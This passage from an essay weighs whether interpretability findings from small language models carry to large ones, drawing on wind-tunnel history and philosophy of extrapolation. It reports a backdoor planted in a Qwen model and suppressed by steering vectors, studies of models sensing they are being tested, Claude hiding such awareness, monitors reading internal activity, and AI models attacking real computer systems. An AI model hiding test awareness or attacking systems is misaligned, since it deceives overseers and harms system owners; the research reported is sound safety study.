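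Researchers can at least make an easy task more varied. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, rewrote the name sentences with three people instead of two, in the passive, or with letters for names. They checked whether a circuit found on one version still explained the model's behaviour on another. Across GPT-2 small, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, each version's circuit passed on the other version in only 3 of 21 pairs, and neither passed in 4. They also found that a circuit found on a mix of two unrelated tasks could score as well as separate circuits for each. A high score like the 87% for GPT-2 small therefore does not prove that a model uses one method throughout.

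In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) traced a separate circuit for each sentence. GPT-2 small's circuits depended strongly on the order of the names, while those of Pythia 160M, a model of similar size, depended on smaller changes in wording. The researchers could put into words 63% of the signals between parts of the model for GPT-2 small, 50% for Pythia and 31% for Gemma 2 2B. The largest model had the lowest figure, but the three models come from different families, so size is only one possible reason.

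## What justifies carrying a finding from small to large

Anyone who applies a result from a small system to a large one assumes that nothing important changes in between. How safe this assumption is depends mainly on whether the researchers knew which quantity governs the result, whether they matched it or at least measured a trend over several sizes, whether they held the other factors fixed, and whether anyone checked the result at full size.

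| Case | Governing quantity | Matched, or a trend? | Other factors fixed? | Full-size check? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eiffel's spheres | Reynolds number | Trend, across the drag crisis | No, turbulence and supports differed | Spheres in free air, a decade later |
| Sperry Messenger | Reynolds number | Matched | Only partly, even after 31 changes to the model | Partly, in flight |
| Tunnel turbulence | Strength and size of the eddies | Neither at first, only a correction factor | Yes, once only the screens changed | Yes, in a full-scale tunnel and in flight |
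| C-141 wing | Mach and Reynolds numbers | Mach matched, Reynolds trend measured in 1975 | No, the roughness strip thickened the boundary layer | Yes, in flight |
| Training loss | Size and amount of text, plus an open list of settings | Trend | Only with thorough tuning | Yes, when someone trains the large network |
| Superposition | Sparsity and features per dimension, in the toy network only | Neither | No, task and loss differed | Partly, in Claude 3 Sonnet |
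| Addition | Unknown | Neither | No, task and data differed | Partly, in Claude 3.5 Haiku |
| Choosing the right name | Unknown | Trend | Within one family of models | Up to 32 billion weights |

Engineers knew the governing quantity, the Reynolds number, in all four of their cases and still drew a wrong conclusion in each, but knowing it helped them find their mistakes. If two tunnels disagree about the same shape at the same Reynolds number, something else must differ between them, and this reasoning led Bacon and Reid to turbulence and supports. Researchers have no such rule for language models. When three models, each with about a billion weights, turned out to depend on different attention heads, the cause could have been the training text, the design, the random start or the test itself.

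A trend is a weaker basis than a match for carrying a finding from small to large, because it covers only the sizes someone has measured and can break beyond them, as it did at the drag crisis. Trends are more reliable for training loss than for test scores.

Many of the errors in both fields came from factors other than size that nobody had held fixed, such as turbulence in the tunnels and the warm-up in Kaplan's small runs. A full-size check can expose such an error, but developers run that check only on the network they decide to train at full size. It will not show whether small runs led them to reject a better design.

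### How networks differ from fluids

Physicists have known the equations of fluid flow since the nineteenth century, and the Reynolds and Mach numbers follow from them. A developer can write down every multiplication a network performs, but what the network learns also depends on the training text, which no short equation describes. Researchers therefore cannot yet list the relevant variables and derive a similar governing number from them. The rule for carrying learning rates to wider networks comes closest, but its assumptions hold only briefly at the start of training.

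Small and large language models also tend to violate the wind tunnel requirement that the two bodies have the same shape. Under Hoffmann's scaling law, the larger model should get more training text. Companies also train their frontier models further, to follow instructions or to reason at length before answering, and a small research model may have had little or none of this training. An engineer builds a scale model from the aircraft's drawings, but a small network normally comes from its own training run, and even a second run at the same size can put the same job in a different attention head.

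AI researchers have another advantage, because models of intermediate size are fairly cheap to train and let them see how a finding changes with scale. The Pythia models covered a wide range of sizes from the start, whereas Lockheed filled the gap between tunnel and flight for the C-141 only in 1975, nine years after Loving's comparison.

The large network is also much easier to examine than an aircraft in flight. Loving had only pressure measurements along one line of a wing, whereas anyone who has the network's weights can record all its internal activity, change one part and rerun the same input. For the leading commercial models, only the companies that own them have this access.

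### The extrapolator's circle

Researchers need the small system mainly when they cannot study the large one thoroughly, but then it is hard to see how they could know that the small one is a fair stand-in. The philosopher Daniel Steel called this problem the extrapolator's circle in *Across the Boundaries* (2008), a book about extrapolation in biology and social science. In his words, the difficulty is to establish that the two systems are similar "without already knowing the causal relationship in the target".

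One response is to assume that a finding carries over unless there is a specific reason to doubt it. Oddly, as Trott points out in *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*, this makes extrapolation easier to justify the less anyone knows about either system.

Another way to justify carrying a finding from small to large is to treat it as a hypothesis and test it on the target. Francesco Guala, a philosopher of economics, took roughly this view. *Comparative process tracing* (Russo, 2009) describes an example that both Guala and Steel discuss. Economists tested designs for auctions of US broadcasting licences in the laboratory, and the real auction in 1994 went as they expected. Steel replied that this doesn't solve the problem of circularity, since people usually use a stand-in because they cannot test the target.

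Steel proposes comparing the two systems only at the stages where they are most likely to differ. His main example is aflatoxin, a poison that causes cancer in rats but apparently not in mice. Researchers could not ethically give it to people to see which animal they resembled, so they compared how the three species break it down. The first phase was similar in all of them. In the second, mice made the poison harmless very effectively, while rats and humans did not. The poison also bound to DNA in rats and caused a particular kind of mutation, and it caused the same kind in human cells in the laboratory. The rat was therefore the better model for humans, and researchers did not have to trace the whole path to cancer in humans to find this out.

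The method has limits. Russo objects that different mechanisms can produce the same pattern of causes and effects, so a successful extrapolation does not establish that the mechanism is the same. The clock and pizza networks, for example, both add perfectly but use different mechanisms. Steel's argument is also limited to whether something has an effect and in which direction, but an aircraft designer needs to know how large the effect is.

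Wind tunnels seem to face this circularity, because the designer needs the answer before the aircraft exists. Engineers got around it with partial checks. Some checks used other aircraft, such as the Fairchild monoplane, to test what a tunnel could predict. Others compared a single stage of the process. Tests on spheres in free air showed how a boundary layer behaves without tunnel turbulence, although they gave no direct information about wings. Blackwell compared one calculated property of the boundary layer at the trailing edge, which he could estimate for an aircraft without flying it.

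These checks failed when engineers misjudged how much they covered. The sphere measurements helped correct the maximum lift of some wings but not their drag. For the C-141, good agreement at Mach 0.75 did not guarantee agreement at Mach 0.85. Dryden's airship example showed that the final figure can agree even when the flow is wrong.

Interpretability researchers also have to choose where in a calculation to compare a small model with a large one. Llama stores the months in a circle, much as the small network stores its numbers, so a comparison at the input would have supported the idea that Llama also uses the clock algorithm. Feucht and colleagues found the difference because they intervened in the middle of the calculation, where Llama was adding ordinary numbers.

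### What counts as the same mechanism

Checking whether two networks share a mechanism requires first deciding what counts as sharing one. Trott proposes five axes of correspondence, adapted from the way neuroscientists compare cells in different animals. Parts of two networks correspond functionally if they do the same job, developmentally if they appear at the same point in training, and positionally if they are in the same place, such as halfway through the layers. They correspond relationally if they connect to other parts in the same way, and configurationally if they occupy the same region of the space of weights or activity.

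Separating these axes makes vague claims of transfer easier to test. The name circuit carries over fairly well on the functional axis and poorly on the positional one, so optimists and pessimists can both cite it correctly. On the developmental axis, Trott measured the growth curves of previous-token heads and found an average correlation of 0.99 between runs of the same size and 0.95 between sizes. But any two curves that start low, rise once and level off at about the same time will correlate strongly, so the 0.95 is less impressive than it looks. Trott also identified the heads by what they attend to, without testing what they contribute to the model's predictions.

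Trott argues that generalisation would still be necessary even if software could soon trace the circuits in every new model, because researchers would need a theory to make sense of so many circuits. Trott accepts that function is probably the only strictly necessary axis of comparison, but argues that the others still matter because agreement on them strengthens the case that two circuits are the same.

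So far the axes mostly describe agreement after researchers have found it. Trott wants to classify models so that researchers can predict which pairs will share which mechanisms. Engineers can already use the Reynolds number to make that kind of prediction about two flows, provided the other conditions hold.

### Small copies of frontier models

Much of the difficulty comes from using small models that nobody designed as copies of the large ones. Upadhyay, Bandi and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, propose addressing this with a law that would require any company releasing a frontier model to also publish an "analog", a model with 0.5 to 5% as many weights. The analog would have the same or a similar design, the same training data and objectives, and further training on the frontier model's outputs. The company would have one to three months to release it, under a licence that lets anyone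 study it.

The proposal depends on the claim that safety methods developed on small models transfer reliably to much larger ones. The most direct evidence for this comes from steering vectors. In one experiment, researchers planted a backdoor in a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, so that a trigger set off unwanted behaviour. They found a steering vector that suppressed the behaviour and translated it for models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, where the trigger's success rate fell from about 100% to below 5%. In another experiment, steering vectors from Llama models with 1 and 3 billion parameters worked about as well in an 8-billion-parameter model as that model's own vectors.

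These results are good, but the largest step in size is eightfold, while a frontier model would be 20 to 200 times as large as its analog. In one case, Vitenko later moved a direction to a model 138 times as large, though its strength needed retuning. Upadhyay and colleagues also argue that abilities grow smoothly with size, but smooth scaling is well established for loss and much less so for abilities.

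The cost estimate raises another problem. Upadhyay and colleagues, who work at the company Martian, put the price of an analog with 8 billion weights at $92,759, including 5,700 processor-hours to train it from scratch. If each processor performs 400 trillion operations a second, which is a good rate for hardware at the price they quote, the total is about 8 × 10²¹ operations. At six operations per weight per token, that is enough for

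8 × 10²¹ / (6 × 8 × 10⁹) ≈ 170 billion tokens

This is little more than half of the text Gopher was trained on, and a small fraction of what a current frontier model is trained on. The analog could therefore train on only a sample of the same data, unless the company spent far more.

Even so, an analog would probably be a better stand-in for the frontier model than most small models available now, because its data, design and later training would be closer to the frontier model's. Outsiders could develop a method on the analog, but only the company could test whether it worked on the frontier model. The proposed law would therefore be stronger if it also required companies to run those tests and publish the results.

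### The laboratory and the frontier

Some researchers defend small networks on different grounds. In a small network, they know the right answer and can sometimes trace every step of the calculation. A finding can be useful even if it doesn't carry over to larger networks, because researchers first have to learn what a good explanation of any network looks like. They can then ask which parts still hold at larger sizes. Biologists study fruit flies in a similar way.

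Known answers also help test tools. Korznikov and colleagues put the features in themselves, which is the only reason they could show that autoencoders miss most of them. This is a calibration, like measuring the drag of a polished sphere before trusting a wind tunnel. A tool that fails on a simple artificial case is suspect on a real model, though one that passes may still fail there.

Experiments can also mislead because of flaws in the model or the tools used to study it. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that this happened with superposition. He helped produce some of the early evidence that single neurons have unrelated meanings, much of it from the image network InceptionV1. He now attributes that evidence mostly to flaws in the network's design and to weak tools. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer made sense, but 99 to 100% did after design changes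 that kept the size and training data the same. Versions across a 300-fold range of sizes were also broadly readable.

Cammarata reports similar results in language models. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, he counted each neuron's positive and negative sides separately and found that about 90% of these sides had one main job. Bricken and colleagues had found a median score of zero for neurons in a one-layer transformer. If Cammarata is right, the small network made large ones look more tangled than they are, and researchers mistook a design fault for the effect of too little room. He presents this as a working hypothesis, and the percentages depend on what counts as one job.

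*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) gives some practical support. In open models, single neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword searches did, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Single neurons also steered behaviour about as well as trained methods did.

Two of the largest interpretability teams have moved towards direct work on current models. Google DeepMind's team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that it had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems it could solve and measure. Neel Nanda's first example in his talk about the change, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, was Anthropic's study of whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 could tell it was being tested.

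Anthropic made a similar change. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that the team had long aimed to explain networks completely, by breaking them into parts and describing how the parts interact, but now gives more weight to work that should help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that written reasoning is becoming a less reliable guide to what models are doing. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so monitors may need to read its internal activity. Another reason is that Claude and other AI models have already misbehaved, for example by attacking real computer systems, and researchers need to find out why.

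A small stand-in is of limited use for investigating why one particular model did one particular thing. Newer tools also make it easier to study that model directly. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one copy of the model under study to describe the model's internal activity in words and a second copy to rebuild that activity from the description. Before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, the tool revealed cases in which Claude believed it was in a test but did not say so. The researchers confirmed these findings by other methods. Lindsey still thinks such tools are not yet reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

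A company that has the large model and an urgent question about it has a strong case for studying that model directly. But it will still need to extrapolate, because a finding about one Claude model may not hold for the next, which will have different training and perhaps a different design. Direct study also depends on tools whose errors are easiest to find in systems where someone knows the right answer, and for now those systems are usually small or artificial.

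### Behaviours that small networks may lack

Small networks are least useful for studying behaviour that appears only in large ones. Two abilities that matter for safety looked like possible examples, but the evidence that they appear only in large networks has become less clear as researchers have tested more models.

A model that is aware of being tested could behave better in a test than in use. In *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) looked for this awareness with linear probes in models of 0.27 to 70 billion parameters. They scored how well each probe separated test prompts from ordinary ones, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Scores rose with model size, and they fitted a power law that they hoped would forecast the awareness of larger models. They left out the Qwen models, which did not follow the trend,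 partly because they suspected those models had already seen the test questions.

*Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (Manek, 2026) used the same test questions on more sizes per family and found no such law. In Gemma 2, the score fell from 0.76 at 2 billion weights to 0.66 at 9 billion and 0.59 at 27 billion. In Qwen2.5, it peaked at 0.79 at 3 billion weights, dropped to 0.69 at 7 billion and then partly recovered. Two checks found no sign that Qwen had memorised the questions, which weakens one reason for excluding it. The two studies used different generations of Gemma, so they do not directly contradict each other. But a law that holds only for some families is a poor basis for forecasting the next model.

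Both studies also report each model's score at its best layer, chosen using the test questions. Models with more layers get more chances at a high score, which could make awareness seem to grow with size, but this bias cannot explain the fall in Gemma.

The signal's location also changed, from near the last layer in Qwen models with 1.5 and 3 billion weights to the first few layers in those with 14 and 32 billion. A monitor placed where the signal was strongest in the small model would therefore be in the wrong place in the large one. A probe can also find a signal that doesn't affect behaviour. The smallest Llama had the highest probe score of all, 0.87, but couldn't report the information the probe found. When Manek asked it directly whether a prompt was a test, it did no better than guessing, and 40% of its answers were unusable.

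The second ability is introspection, in the narrow sense of noticing a change to one's own internal activity. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), Lindsey added the direction for a concept to a model's activity and asked whether it noticed an injected thought. The model succeeded only if it answered yes and named the concept. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time, with almost no false alarms.

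Later work found signs of the ability in much smaller models. *Latent Introspection* (2026) reports that changing only the prompt raised the detection rate from 0.3% to 39.9%. A researcher who used only the first prompt would have concluded that the ability was absent. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) covers six Llama and Gemma models with 1 to 26 billion weights. Every model above 1 billion beat chance, and larger models generally did better, though not in every case. On a task that involved comparing the strength of injections, three Gemma models scored about 85, 90 and 95% in order of size. These scores cannot be compared with Claude's 20%, because Claude had to answer an open question.

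Researchers also disagree about what these tests measure. Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald found that open models could often detect that something was odd, but their descriptions of it were made up. The models also could not reliably distinguish a change to their internal activity from a matched change to their input text. If small models detect only that something is unusual while a larger one can recognise the injected concept, a score that rises with model size would combine two abilities.

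If a small model lacks a behaviour, researchers can try training it to show that behaviour, as the work on introspection fine-tuning does. Prandtl did something similar with his trip wire. But the roughness strip on the C-141 model produced the right kind of boundary layer with the wrong thickness. A small model trained to introspect may likewise give the right answers by a different mechanism, so researchers would still have to compare its internal workings with those of a large model that introspects without such training.
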